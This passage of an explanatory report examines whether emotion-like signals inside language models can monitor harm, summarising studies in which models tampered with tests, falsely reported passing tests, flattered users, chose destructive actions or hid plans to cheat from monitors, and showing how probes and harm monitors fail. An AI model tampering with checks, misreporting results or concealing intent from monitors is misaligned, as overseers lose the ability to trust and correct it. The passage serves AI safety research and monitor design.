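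But Anthropic chose these examples because it already knew about the misconduct, and the examples don't show how often the same features are active in harmless sessions. The model also sometimes revealed its misconduct in its written reasoning. It called its permissions workaround "sneaky" and explained why it had widened the margin of error. An LLM judge checking that reasoning for misconduct could have caught both cases without access to the activations.

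### Testing the idea on three open models

In *Breaking Bad*, a November 2026 study of models with publicly available weights, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues came closest to testing Peiris's idea. They built a vector for a situation, "this task is going badly". They had Qwen3.6-27B, GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma-4-31B write stories about 50 tasks, such as tuning a piano or recovering data from a damaged backup. Half the instructions called for the task to go well and half for it to go badly, and the stories could not use emotional words or say outright how things were going. None of the stories involved cheating. The vector is the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of story, with neutral directions removed as before.

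The reading rose as the researchers increased the number of times they said a model's fix had failed, and levelled off after about ten failures. It did not rise in the same way when they changed the number of seconds the test had taken, which was given in the same sentence.

They then gave Qwen a programming task with contradictory tests, where the honest response was to report that the task was impossible. Without intervention, the model tampered with the tests in 97% of runs, against explicit instructions. The table shows the effect of subtracting equal amounts of different vectors.

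| Vector subtracted | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| None | 97% |
| Nostalgia | 83% |
| Task is impossible | 80% |
| Task is hard but progressing | 77% |
| Desperation | 64% |
| Task is going badly | 39% |

Subtracting the "going badly" vector, which represents a situation, therefore reduced cheating more than subtracting the desperation vector, as Peiris might have predicted. But the researchers also split the "going badly" vector into the part it shared with 53 emotion vectors, mainly a blend of desperate, overwhelmed, ashamed and frustrated, and the remainder. At the same strength, subtracting the emotional part cut cheating to 33%, while subtracting the remainder cut it only to 70%.

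This is evidence against the idea that emotion vectors only weakly reflect whatever drives the cheating. It doesn't settle the dispute, because the 53 emotion vectors may also contain information about situations, and the researchers can't separate emotion from situation by subtraction. A broad mixture of negative emotions was more effective at influencing the cheating than desperation alone.

The reading gave moderately good advance warning of cheating in Qwen. The researchers compared 48 runs with cheating and 48 without, measuring how much the reading rose in the turns before the cheating, or before a comparable turn in the honest runs. The AUROC was 0.77 for the whole vector, 0.80 for the emotional part and 0.75 for the remainder. Readings for guilt, shame and remorse also rose, and readings for calm fell.

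If 1% of runs involved cheating, and a detector of about this quality caught 40% of those runs and wrongly flagged 10% of the others, only about 4% of the runs it flagged would involve cheating. A real monitor would also have a harder task than the one in the study, because nobody would know in advance when a model might cheat. The monitor would have to check every turn, which would create many more chances for false alarms.

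No fixed threshold separated the runs with cheating from those without, because 73% of the runs without cheating at some point reached the level at which the model cheated in other runs. The rise within a run was more informative than the level, but the reading fell again after the model cheated, and by the end of the run it was almost as low as in runs on a solvable task. It stayed high in runs where the model kept failing honestly, so a reviewer who looked only at the final readings would suspect the honest runs.

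The results also differed between models. In GPT-OSS, readings were similarly high in runs with cheating and in honest failures, so the alarm detected that a task was going badly but didn't predict whether the model would cheat. In Gemma, the reading rose before cheating on impossible programming tasks, though less clearly than in Qwen. On a business task where Gemma could copy a competitor's work, steering with either the "going badly" vector or the desperation vector had no effect. The instructions were unclear about whether copying was allowed, and Gemma didn't seem to treat it as cheating. An emotion probe may therefore miss harmful actions that the model doesn't treat as wrong.

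Too much steering produced a different harm. When the researchers doubled the amount they subtracted from Qwen, it stopped tampering with the tests, but in 13 of 20 runs it repeatedly reported that the test had passed, even right after a message that it had failed. A developer who measured only tampering would have recorded a complete success, although the model was now giving users the same false report as the coding assistant. Even the smaller steering amount was about ten times the reading's natural rise before cheating, so ordinary changes in the reading probably explain only part of ordinary cheating.

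Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues compared internal directions with each other, but not with a judge reading the transcript. They cite work by Bergen and colleagues in which probes caught reward hacking that monitors of written reasoning had missed. Because those probes were trained on examples of hacking, the result supports looking inside the model for harm but only indirectly supports looking there for emotion.

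### More models, and a vector for pain

Studies of open models suggest that Anthropic's basic finding about emotion vectors isn't peculiar to Claude. In Claude, the main dimension along which Sofroniew and colleagues' 171 vectors differ had a correlation of 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant the emotions are. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) found a correlation of 0.72 in a version of Google's Gemma that had not been trained to act as an assistant. A second dimension in Gemma matched ratings of arousal about as well as in Claude, but only in late layers and with the full set of emotions, so the study doesn't count it as replicated.

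*The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (2026) takes the Gemma result as evidence that models distinguish pleasant from unpleasant emotions before developers train them to behave well. That makes sense if models learn the distinction from human writing, but it also means that the distinction alone is weak evidence about misconduct. In Gemma, much of the structure was already present in the fixed lists of numbers that represent individual tokens before the network processes any context, which correlated with pleasantness at 0.48. A probe's reading could therefore partly reflect the same word associations as a sentiment list.

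The replications examined how emotions are arranged, not whether they predict harm. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, went further and tested behaviour. They derived a pain vector in each of 25 open models by contrasting sentences about physical, psychological, social, moral and cognitive pain with sentences about fear, anger, bad events, painless sensations and neutral facts. The models came from five families and had 2 billion to 72 billion parameters. On natural-language sentences, the vector distinguished those about pain from the others with an AUROC of at least 0.93 in every model.

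The vector responded when someone in a conversation harmed the model, but not when the model observed a user's suffering. Vectors for fear and negative emotion did the opposite. This difference partly addresses the problem of whose emotion a probe measures.

Tagliabue and colleagues then let models choose between buttons, some of which deleted a user's photos, another model's weights or the model's own weights. Without steering, Qwen 2.5 models chose a harmful button in 0–5% of trials. With the pain vector added, or after training to similar effect, they did so in 51–94% of trials, even when the button offered nothing in return. When the 32-billion-parameter model had to delete something harmful or something harmless, it chose the harmful deletion 94% of the time. Its accuracy on factual questions stayed at about 69%, so the steering had not simply broken the model.

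Adding a fear vector of the same size led to far fewer harmful choices. The researchers conclude that the pain vector seems to disrupt the model's avoidance of harm rather than make it seek relief. The experiment used older models and an artificial choice, and it doesn't show that a naturally high pain reading predicts harm. But it does show a negative vector greatly increasing destructive actions, whereas frustration and paranoia vectors reduced them in Mythos Preview.

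### Is there one sign to watch for?

The steering results show that the signal doesn't mean the same thing across models and kinds of harm, so it can't serve as a general alarm. Each row below describes what happened when researchers changed the signal, but the effect of "loving" comes from Williams's summary of the Sonnet 4.5 research.

| Model | Behaviour | What increased it | What reduced it |
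|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5, early version | Blackmail | More desperate, less nervous | More calm |
| Sonnet 4.5 | Reward hacking | More desperate, less calm | More calm |
| Sonnet 4.5 | Sycophancy | More loving | – |
| Mythos Preview, early version | Destructive actions | More peaceful or relaxed | More frustration or paranoia |
| Qwen3.6 | Reward hacking | More "going badly" | Less "going badly" |
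| Gemma 4 | Copying a competitor's work | No effect found | No effect found |
| Qwen 2.5 | Harmful deletions | More pain | – |

Results are most consistent for reward hacking on tasks that a model keeps failing. In Claude, Qwen and Gemma, negative emotion signals either rose before reward hacking or increased it. In GPT-OSS, subtracting the "going badly" vector reduced cheating from 18.7% to 4.0%. However, adding the vector did not increase cheating, and its readings couldn't identify which attempts involved cheating. A developer might reasonably inspect a long, failing programming task when the desperation signal rises.

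Using the same rule for an agent with access to live databases would be a mistake, because a relaxed reading may be the worse sign there. Triggering the alarm at both extremes wouldn't solve this, since it would flag honest work both when it was going badly and when it was going well. It could also still miss a carefully planned concealment that produced no strong emotional reading.

The relationship between valence and what models prefer varies from model to model. In Sonnet 4.5, how much the model preferred an activity correlated at 0.71 with readings for "blissful" and at −0.74 with readings for "hostile". When Anthropic later tested four models on 3,600 tasks, preference correlated with arousal in all of them, at 0.35 to 0.43, but its correlation with valence ranged from −0.14 to 0.22. Before using an emotion probe, a developer would have to establish what a high reading means for each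 model and each kind of harm, and check again when the model changes.

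## What happens when models are trained on the signal?

An affect signal can be a fair guide to a model's conduct while a developer only monitors it, but stop being one when the developer trains the model to improve the signal. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, the model writes replies, a program gives each one a score called a reward, and training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. The model learns whatever raises the score, whether or not the developer intended it.

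### Two ways to earn a thank-you

Suppose a chatbot helps people fix spreadsheets, and its developer uses a sentiment score to count the users who reply warmly. The chatbot solves half the problems. Users reply warmly 80% of the time when it succeeds and 30% of the time when it fails, perhaps out of politeness. Overall, 55% of users reply warmly, and the chatbot has solved the problem for 73% of them.

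The developer then trains the chatbot to get warm replies more often. The chatbot could become better at fixing spreadsheets. It could also start praising people's work, so that 90% of the users it helps and 70% of those it doesn't help reply warmly.

| | Before training | Solves every problem | Only adds praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Users who reply warmly | 55% | 80% | 80% |
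| Share of warm users whom the chatbot helped | 73% | 100% | 56% |

The chatbot would have to fix every spreadsheet to reach 80% without praise, but with praise it gets there without fixing any more than before, and the developer's chart looks the same either way. The signal has also lost most of its value for monitoring, because a user who replies warmly now has a 56% chance of having been helped, compared with 50% for a user picked at random. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people make it a target.

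### Rewarding chatbots for users' reactions

Researchers were rewarding chatbots for positive user sentiment before ChatGPT existed. For *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) built a website where people could talk to more than 40 dialogue models. They argued that asking people to rate replies by hand doesn't scale, so they looked for preferences in the conversations. Among other things, they rewarded models for positive sentiment in the user's reply, a change from negative to positive sentiment, longer conversations and more words typed by the user.

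They trained new models on the recorded conversations, which let them test a model before it talked to anyone. They also penalised it for moving away from the original model. In simplified form, the training maximised:

*average reward* / *c* − *divergence from the original model*

The divergence measures how differently the two models choose words, and a larger *c* makes the reward count for less. The penalty keeps the model close to realistic language and discourages it from repeating a few phrases. But the penalty doesn't depend on whether a change is helpful or flattering, and adding "Great question!" to a reply is a small change. Jaques and colleagues report that their method clearly outperformed earlier ones in live conversations. This shows that a model can learn from such rewards, but it doesn't show that cheerful users received better help.

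Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried a similar idea on Meta's AI chatbot in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. Users can add a heart, called a Love Reaction, to a message, and do so for about 1 message in 1,000. The researchers trained a classifier on a million messages to predict which ones would get a heart.

The classifier worked well for measurement, with an AUROC of 0.85 on later conversations. The researchers also used it to score replies from ten versions of the chatbot, none directly trained to get hearts. The average scores correlated at 0.95 with changes in how often real users gave hearts.

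But it sometimes gave valid refusals lower scores, because people seldom react with a heart when a chatbot refuses a request. Filtering the training examples for safety barely helped. It was also poor at distinguishing factual from non-factual replies.

Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a Llama 3 model. The rewards for helpfulness and safety had weights of 0.7 and 0.3 in all three, but the weight on predicted hearts varied. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

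| | No weight on hearts | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations in tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase amounts to about three more hearts per 10,000 messages. The smaller increase is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 19%.

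The farewells are a case of reward hacking. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart, because people often give one at the end of a pleasant chat. The version with the highest weight learned to end conversations for no reason. When one user typed gibberish, it said goodbye, then repeated the goodbye after each further message. Both versions trained for hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version that wasn't. They also sounded more cheerful, according to a sentiment classifier and the researchers' reading.

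The classifier still predicted hearts. Its average score rose by 18% and 33% in the two versions, close to the real increases. But hearts were a weaker indicator of usefulness than the classifier's score was of hearts. A developer who checked only whether the classifier still predicted hearts would have missed the problem.

Han and colleagues generally found that hearts and helpfulness were positively correlated, yet helpfulness fell as they put more weight on hearts. Part of the fall may have occurred because more weight on hearts left less for the other goals. The helpfulness score is also another model's estimate, not a count of people helped. The researchers suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when the helpfulness score is high. The chatbot could then still earn a reward for saying goodbye at the end of a conversation, but not in the middle.

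### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a failure that involved users' ratings. On April 25, 2025, the company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

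OpenAI trains its models on several rewards at once, including ones for correct, safe and helpful answers. This update added one based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI still considers such ratings useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it believes the update's changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings probably made the sycophancy worse, since users sometimes prefer a reply that agrees with them.

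This was an early assessment, and the company hadn't isolated the effect of the ratings. The update also changed other things, including how the model used its memory of past conversations. Still, the explanation fits the finding that users gave high ratings to Claude conversations that could distort their beliefs.

Before release, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. But such trials rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so they would tend to favour a model trained to get good ratings. The results of the company's other tests also looked good, but none of its release tests measured sycophancy.

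Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI chose the good results over their impressions and released the update. It began to withdraw the update three days after finishing the release, and later said that releasing it was "the wrong call".

In this case, the testers' sense of the model's tone was a better warning than the measurements. The testers knew how the company wanted the model to behave, whereas users were only saying whether they liked it. OpenAI has since committed to blocking releases over problems like this based on testers' judgment, even if user trials go well.

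### What lower toxicity scores cost

Training a model to lower a score can also have side effects. Two 2021 studies examined "detoxification", which at the time meant using toxicity classifiers or labelled examples to make a language model produce less toxic text.

*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) found that simple methods were very effective at lowering scores on the RealToxicityPrompts test, but the models then covered less of the language used by marginalised groups and less of the text about them. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) prompted detoxified models with text that was in different dialects or mentioned different groups. The models had become less useful for African American English and for text that mentioned minorities, on both automatic measures and human ratings.

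Xu and colleagues traced this to misleading patterns in the toxicity datasets. If a dialect often appears in examples labelled toxic, a model that learns to avoid those examples may also learn to avoid the dialect.

The error rates that Sap and colleagues found for tweets show how large the effect could be. Suppose a developer uses one of their classifiers to filter 10,000 inoffensive posts, 1,000 of them in African American English. It would wrongly remove 46.3% of those and 9.0% of the rest, leaving 537 posts in the dialect and 8,190 others, so the dialect's share would fall from 10% to about 6%. Filtering mistakes affect how the model writes for everyone, whereas the same mistake by a moderator removes a single post.

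Welbl and colleagues also found that after strong detoxification, human raters often disagreed with the high toxicity scores that remained. Some of this could be because toxic replies had become rarer. Suppose 100 of a model's 1,000 replies are toxic. A classifier that flags 90% of toxic replies and 3% of harmless ones will flag 90 toxic replies and 27 harmless ones, so 77% of its flags are correct. If training reduces the number of toxic replies to 10, the same classifier will flag 9 toxic replies and about 30 harmless ones, so only 23% of its flags are correct. A developer who keeps training the model to lower the score will then mostly be removing harmless text.

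Both studies used models that came before ChatGPT, so neither shows whether current models lose dialects in the same way. A developer who filters text today with a similarly biased classifier would still run the same risk.

### Can training teach a model to hide distress?

If a developer penalises a model whenever it writes things like "I'm hopeless, I give up," the model might avoid the penalty either by no longer getting into whatever internal state leads to those words or by getting into that state without writing them.

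Sofroniew and colleagues warn that such training could teach models to mask their internal representations, which they call "a form of learned deception" that could spread to other behaviour. This could be worse for oversight than open distress, because if desperation makes a model more likely to cheat, a model trained to sound calm might cheat just as often with less warning.

The steering experiments with Claude Sonnet 4.5 support part of this argument by showing that desperation inside a model can increase cheating without being visible in its words. But they don't show that training a model to sound calm would produce the same combination.

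The most direct test suggests the opposite. Soligo and colleagues trained Gemma to prefer calm answers to frustrated ones, then estimated emotion from activations in the model's middle layers. Their estimates were significantly lower than before training, even when the model was processing highly frustrated text.

Soligo and colleagues also trained only some of Gemma's layers. Training layers 30 to 35 worked nearly as well as training all of them, but training only layers 40 and later did not effectively reduce distress. If the fix had only blocked unhappy words at the end, training the later layers should have been enough. This is good evidence that the fix affected more than Gemma's wording, but it comes from one model. They suggest that Gemma may not be capable of strategically managing the emotions it shows, because its breakdowns are incoherent. They worry more about hidden emotions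 in more capable models.

If Peiris is right that emotion vectors stand in for the model's situation, a retrained model with a lower emotion reading might still represent the fact that it has no honest way to finish a task. That representation could lie in a direction that emotion measurements don't cover. A developer would also need to check whether the retrained model cheats more or less often than before on such tasks.

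Soligo and colleagues are especially wary of training on a model's written reasoning, because that could remove a useful warning without fixing the cause. They cite a 2025 study in which Baker and colleagues penalised a model for revealing in its reasoning that it meant to cheat. The model learned to hide its intention and kept cheating.

That is stronger evidence that training can hide a warning sign, but it concerns plans to cheat, not emotions. Cheating still increased that model's reward, so training favored keeping the plan and hiding it. Distress may not increase a model's reward, and if it doesn't, training could remove it altogether. If distress helped lead the model to a rewarded shortcut, the two cases would be more alike.

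Sofroniew and colleagues suggest only as a possibility that masking emotion might make a model deceptive in other ways. Comparisons with people don't settle the question either, since some psychological research suggests that people who practise suppressing anxious or angry thoughts end up with fewer of them.

Both groups of researchers would prefer to prevent the problem earlier in training. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest choosing training text that shows resilience and composure, and say that strengthening representations of calm could reduce cheating on programming tasks. Even if that worked, it could have side effects, since adding "peaceful" and "relaxed" vectors in Mythos Preview led to more destructive actions.

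### Keeping the monitor out of training

A developer can avoid some of these problems by never training on the signal used for monitoring. Anthropic followed this rule with Mythos Preview. During training, the company regularly sampled transcripts and measured features linked to reward hacking, deception, distress and other concerns. It flagged a transcript if a feature's highest reading was in the top 1% relative to a reference set. Claude then helped sort the flagged transcripts and discard uninteresting ones, such as those where the model was only reading about deception. People reviewed the most worrying groups.

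Anthropic sometimes fixed training problems that it found this way, but it "never used feature activations as a direct training signal". In one case, Mythos Preview had to delete files as part of a code change, but a bug left it without a tool for doing so. It emptied the files instead, and a feature for "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" became active while it considered this. The solution was valid, but Anthropic was concerned that rewarding it might teach the model to ignore restrictions that it internally represents as moral.

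A developer who finds such a case can supply the missing tool. Training the model to lower its guilt reading would be riskier, because the model might learn to work around restrictions without raising that reading, perhaps by representing the same information in a direction the monitor doesn't measure. A low reading would then no longer be evidence of good conduct.

The drawback of this rule is that the developer can't use the monitor to correct the model directly. If a probe detects misconduct that no other test finds, the developer has to find the cause and fix it by hand. That takes time, and some misconduct may continue because the developer has no better way to train against it.

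The separation is also incomplete. Suppose 100 training tasks are faulty, the monitor finds 60 of them, and the developer repairs those. The monitor now reports no faults, although 40 remain. It is no worse at detecting faults, but a clean report has become weaker evidence that none exist. Repairing tasks still puts much less pressure on the monitor than direct training does. Han and colleagues adjusted their model in roughly 10,000 steps, each of which could exploit a flaw in the reward, whereas people repairing tasks make far fewer changes and can think about each one.

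Developers who train on an affect signal can keep another measurement out of training to check the result. Soligo and colleagues did this when they trained Gemma on its wording and then examined its activations. If they had also trained on the activations, a drop in the internal readings would have been much weaker evidence that the model had changed as intended.

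## How can an affect signal be tested and used?

Keeping an affect signal out of training preserves whatever information it carries about harm, but the developer still has to measure how much it carries. Checking whether flagged conversations are harmful more often than unflagged ones is not enough, because a detector that only detects task failure could pass that check. Most of the negative affect that Anthropic recorded followed a failed task, and failed tasks may well involve more harm than successful ones.

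### A flag that tracks failure

Suppose an assistant has 1,000,000 conversations in a month and fails at the task in 100,000 of them. Of these failures, 5% are harmful, and an affect detector flags 40% of all failures. Of the 900,000 successes, 0.5% are harmful (the assistant might write a convincing fake invoice for a fraudster), and the detector flags 1% of all successes. Within each group, the detector flags harmful and harmless conversations at the same rate.

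| | Conversations | Harmful | Flagged | Flagged and harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task failed | 100,000 | 5,000 | 40,000 | 2,000 |
| Task succeeded | 900,000 | 4,500 | 9,000 | 45 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 9,500 | 49,000 | 2,045 |

Of the flagged conversations, 4.2% are harmful, compared with 0.8% of the unflagged ones. From these rates alone, a developer would conclude that flagged conversations are about five times as likely to be harmful.

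But the harm rate is the same for flagged and unflagged conversations, at 5% among the failures and 0.5% among the successes. Once the developer knows whether the task failed, the flag gives no further information about harm. A reviewer who read 1,000 flagged conversations would find about 42 harmful ones, compared with about 50 in 1,000 failures picked at random. The detector also misses 78% of the harmful conversations, and in most of those it misses, the task succeeded.

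Statisticians call this conditional independence. The flag and harm are correlated overall but independent given the outcome of the task:

*P*(harm | flag, failure) = *P*(harm | no flag, failure)

The same holds with "success" in place of "failure". If instead 8% of the flagged failures and 3% of the unflagged ones were harmful, there would still be 5,000 harmful failures, but the developer could use the flag to tell which failures were more likely to be harmful. A test has to distinguish these two situations, which the overall correlation can't do.

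A flag that only tracks failure can still help a developer who has no other way to detect it. The developer should call the flag a failure detector and expect it to miss harm in successful tasks.

### A test with rejections held fixed

*Emotion probes* and emotional wording can give different results in this kind of test. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) examined models whose answers a user kept rejecting. Rejection increased both frustration and rule-breaking, as task failure did in the example. The researchers then tested whether frustration still predicted misbehaviour in 72 new scenarios after adjusting for the number of rejections.

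Probes for frustration and desperation predicted misbehavior when the researchers read them on the reply just before each opportunity to misbehave, but an LLM judge's frustration score did not. This is some of the best evidence for looking inside a model, because it directly compares the model's activations with its words.

The added information was modest, though. An increase of one standard deviation in either probe's reading raised the log-odds of misbehaviour by 0.27, which multiplies the odds by about 1.3. A model that misbehaved 10% of the time at an average reading would do so about 13% of the time at the higher one. Adjusting for the number of rejections doesn't remove other differences between conversations, such as task difficulty. The frustration probe's reading also did not change significantly on puzzles that the judge rated as highly frustrating, so the probe can't simply be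 a more accurate measure of what the judge rated.

### Building the test set

Labels for harm should not depend on tone. A developer can ask people to label harm from the commands the model ran, the files it changed and the sources for its claims, instead of asking whether the conversation looks bad. If the labelers need to read the conversation, another model can first restate it in neutral prose, and someone can check that the facts are unchanged. Abuse needs a separate label because its tone is part of the harm.

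Labellers should also record task failure and user dissatisfaction separately. As Saito and colleagues point out, satisfaction depends on whether a reply meets the user's needs or goals, so it isn't the same as positive sentiment.

Some harm takes too long to appear for anyone to label it in a transcript. In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, Akpinar, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) argue that psychological harm can't be monitored directly, since it may build up over repeated conversations and depends heavily on the user's circumstances. They instead label behaviour in the model's replies that is a risk factor for such harm. Developers can test a detector against these labels, but the labels are also a proxy, so a match shows that the detector tracks risky behaviour, not that it tracks harm.

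Next, the developer should deliberately collect a few hundred cases of each of the four combinations of tone and conduct, including calm deception and distressed but correct refusals. A random sample would contain too few cases of some combinations. In the example, 1,000 random conversations would contain about ten harmful ones, and the detector would flag about two of those.

The results then need reweighting to match the mix of upset and calm tones among harmful conversations in ordinary use. Suppose a detector flags 90% of the harmful conversations with an upset tone and 5% of those with a calm tone. On a test set with equal numbers of each, its recall is 47.5%. If 80% of the harmful conversations in ordinary use are calm, its recall falls to 22%.

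A developer can test what the detector responds to by rewriting a report. For the agent that copied 47,902 of 48,210 customer records and reported copying them all, the developer can write cheerful, flat and anxious versions of the false report and see how much the score changes. The developer can also do the reverse, keeping the wording the same and changing the log so that the report becomes true. HateCheck used a similar method with pairs of hateful and harmless messages.

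An affect detector is supposed to respond to tone, so a large change in the first test isn't a defect in itself. But it means the detector could fail on a new model that has the same faults and a calmer style. Emotion probes need extra care in this test because a model's activations may differ between reading a rewritten reply and writing its own.

### Comparison with a failure detector

Any detector catches more harm if it flags more conversations, so a fair comparison sets both detectors to the same false-alarm rate, the share of harmless conversations they flag. The affect detector in the example flags 46,955 of 990,500 harmless conversations (4.7%) and catches 21.5% of the harm. If a perfect failure detector flagged just under half the failures at random, it would raise the same number of false alarms and catch 26% of the harm.

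Detectors of actual failures also make mistakes. Baidya, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *When Evidence is Sparse*, trained one using only the final outcome of each conversation or agent session. With a simple threshold, its best accuracy ranged from 68% to 95% across five collections, which included customer support, appointment booking and agents using software tools. It also cost less than a thousandth as much per decision as asking GPT-5.2 for a judgment at every step, so an affect detector has no obvious cost advantage over it.

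Their data also suggest that averaging tone over a whole conversation could hide a few important messages among many ordinary ones. Three language models rated only 5–11% of the turns in failed conversations as highly relevant to the failure. On average, the first such turn came between 59% and 84% of the way through.

A detector trained on conversations may itself use tone to predict failure. For the conditional test, it is safer to judge failure by the result, such as whether the software passed its tests. Otherwise the developer may compare two measures of tone and conclude that neither adds anything.

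### When a harm monitor follows refusals

Harm monitors that don't measure emotion can have a similar problem. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) studied monitors that use a model's activations to detect harmful requests. Models usually refuse such requests, so a monitor that only predicted refusal would seem to detect harm well. But it would miss the harmful requests the model was willing to help with, which are the ones a developer most needs to be warned about. A distress probe could have the same fault if the model tends to be distressed when it refuses.

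The researchers took readings from 15 open models at the end of the user's request and at the last point before the reply. To see whether a score followed refusals, they compared prompts that had the same harm label and that the same share of other models had refused. Matching on other models' refusals matters because an obviously dangerous request tends to get a high score and a refusal from almost any model, even if the score carries no information about that model's decision.

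Their main test uses pairs of models, A and B, and only the prompts that one refused and the other answered. Let π_AB be the AUROC with which A's score picks out A's refusals among these prompts, and let π_BA be the same for B. The test statistic is:

Π = π_AB + π_BA − 1

If both scores depended only on the prompt, and in the same way, they would rank the prompts identically. Because A refused exactly the prompts that B answered, an AUROC of 0.7 for A would then mean 0.3 for B, and Π would be 0. If each score instead depended on its own model's decision, both AUROCs would tend to exceed 0.5 and Π would be positive.

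For Latent Guard, an existing monitor of this kind, Π was 0.04 at the end of the request and 0.23 just before the reply. For a direct estimate of each model's probability of starting with a refusal, Π was about 0.45. The earlier reading therefore mostly reflected the request, and the later one largely reflected what the model was about to do.

Mishra and colleagues then tested detection on 2,248 reworded prompts. Some were harmful requests in slang, in dialect or with a respectable-sounding justification. Others were harmless requests with violent words added, or placed inside text people use to get around refusals. The researchers set every monitor to flag as many harmless prompts as the model refused, which was typically 4.5%.

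| Detector | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|
| The model's own refusal | 32% |
| Latent Guard, end of request | 23% |
| Classifier using word frequencies | 24% |
| Latent Guard, just before the reply | 44% |
| Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier | 40% |

Latent Guard did best just before the reply, but at that point it mainly detected the coming refusal. Part of its advantage also came from the researchers identifying refusals by searching for stock phrases. Of 135 audited replies to harmful prompts that this method had counted as answers, only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or sanitised answers, or refusals in different words.

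Testing only on prompts from the same sources as the training data would have missed the weakness. The activation monitors had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on those prompts, but the median AUROC for Latent Guard at the end of the request was 0.62 on the reworded prompts.

The choice of harmless cases also mattered. Probes trained on 2,000 harmful and 2,000 harmless examples did well on harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a request for synonyms of "happy" that the user could "murder" in an essay. But when the researchers set the threshold using only harmless prompts of this kind, a simple probe at the end of the request flagged 59% of the harmless prompts wrapped in text for evading refusals. The models themselves refused 4% of these. Testing an affect detector only on cheerful harmless conversations would be similarly misleading, because it would leave out angry users with nothing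 to complain about.

The study's method is more likely to apply elsewhere than its percentages are, because it covers open models with up to 32 billion parameters and set each model's threshold using only about 24 flagged harmless prompts. The study also concerns harmful requests, whereas much of the harm in agents' work comes from what they do with harmless requests.

### Dialects and languages

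A detector can have an acceptable false-alarm rate overall but a bad one for a smaller group. Suppose 9,000 of 10,000 harmless conversations are in the most common dialect and the other 1,000 are in a second dialect. If the detector flags 4% of the first group and 20% of the second, its overall false-alarm rate is 5.6%. That would meet a 6% limit, even though the rate is five times as high for the second dialect.

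Missed harm should be broken down in the same way, because the tweet classifiers that over-flagged African American English also missed more bad tweets in white-aligned English. To compare languages, the developer can translate a conversation while keeping the conduct the same. Native speakers should check the result, because a literal translation can turn a polite request into a rude one.

More varied examples may fix some of these errors. In Mishra and colleagues' work, surface changes such as dialect, slang and misspellings lowered Latent Guard's AUROC by 0.08 when it was trained on 100 examples of each class, but by only 0.02 when it was trained on 2,000. Persuasive justifications still lowered AUROC with the larger training set, so extra data may help with unfamiliar spelling but leave a more serious weakness in place.

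### Matching the use to the errors

Whether a detector is good enough depends on what happens after a flag, or after no flag.

| Use | Errors it can bear | Errors that spoil it |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of product health | Many false alarms and misses, if their rates stay steady | A change in who the users are or how they write |
| Choice of conversations for review | As many false alarms as reviewers have time to read | Finding less harm than a failure detector or random choice |
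| Trend alarm after an update | Steady errors | An update that changes tone and conduct separately |
| Automatic block | Misses, if other safeguards exist | More than a few false alarms |
| Evidence of safety | Some false alarms | Misses |

Measuring product health is the use that best tolerates errors, because the developer only needs a reason to investigate. Zhao and colleagues built a system that traces users' dissatisfaction to its source. A person reviews the proposed fixes, so a false alarm wastes only some computing and a little of the reviewer's time.

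Reviewing individual conversations requires a more accurate detector, but low precision can be acceptable if harm is rare and serious. A cheap detector can also select the conversations that a more expensive one reads. Akpinar and colleagues put a classifier for risky behaviour in front of an LLM judge and cut calls to the judge by 97.1% on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. If an affect detector were used in place of their classifier, the system could catch only the harm that the detector flagged, which is 21.5% in the example, however good the judge was.

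A trend alarm can fail even when the detector hasn't changed. The table shows how three possible updates would each affect the example if everything else stayed the same.

| Update | Flags | Harmful conversations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49,000 | 9,500 |
| Failures rise from 100,000 to 120,000 | 56,800 | 10,400 |
| Harm among successes doubles to 1% | 49,000 | 14,000 |
| Calmer wording halves the flags on failures | 29,000 | 9,500 |

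The alarm works for the first update. It gives no warning of the second, which is much more harmful, and makes the third look like a large improvement. A developer can avoid being misled by the third by running the old and new models on the same tasks and checking whether tone has changed while conduct has stayed the same.

Automatic blocking is a poor use of this detector because it would stop 23 harmless conversations for every harmful one, and many of the people affected would already be struggling with a failed task. More false alarms could be acceptable with a milder response, such as asking the user to confirm before an agent deletes anything. Baidya and colleagues note that the best timing also depends on the setting, since a safety-critical system may need early warnings, while avoiding costly false alarms may matter more for a busy support service. Blocking is easier to justify for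 verbal abuse, because a hostility detector measures something close to the harm.

### What silence is worth

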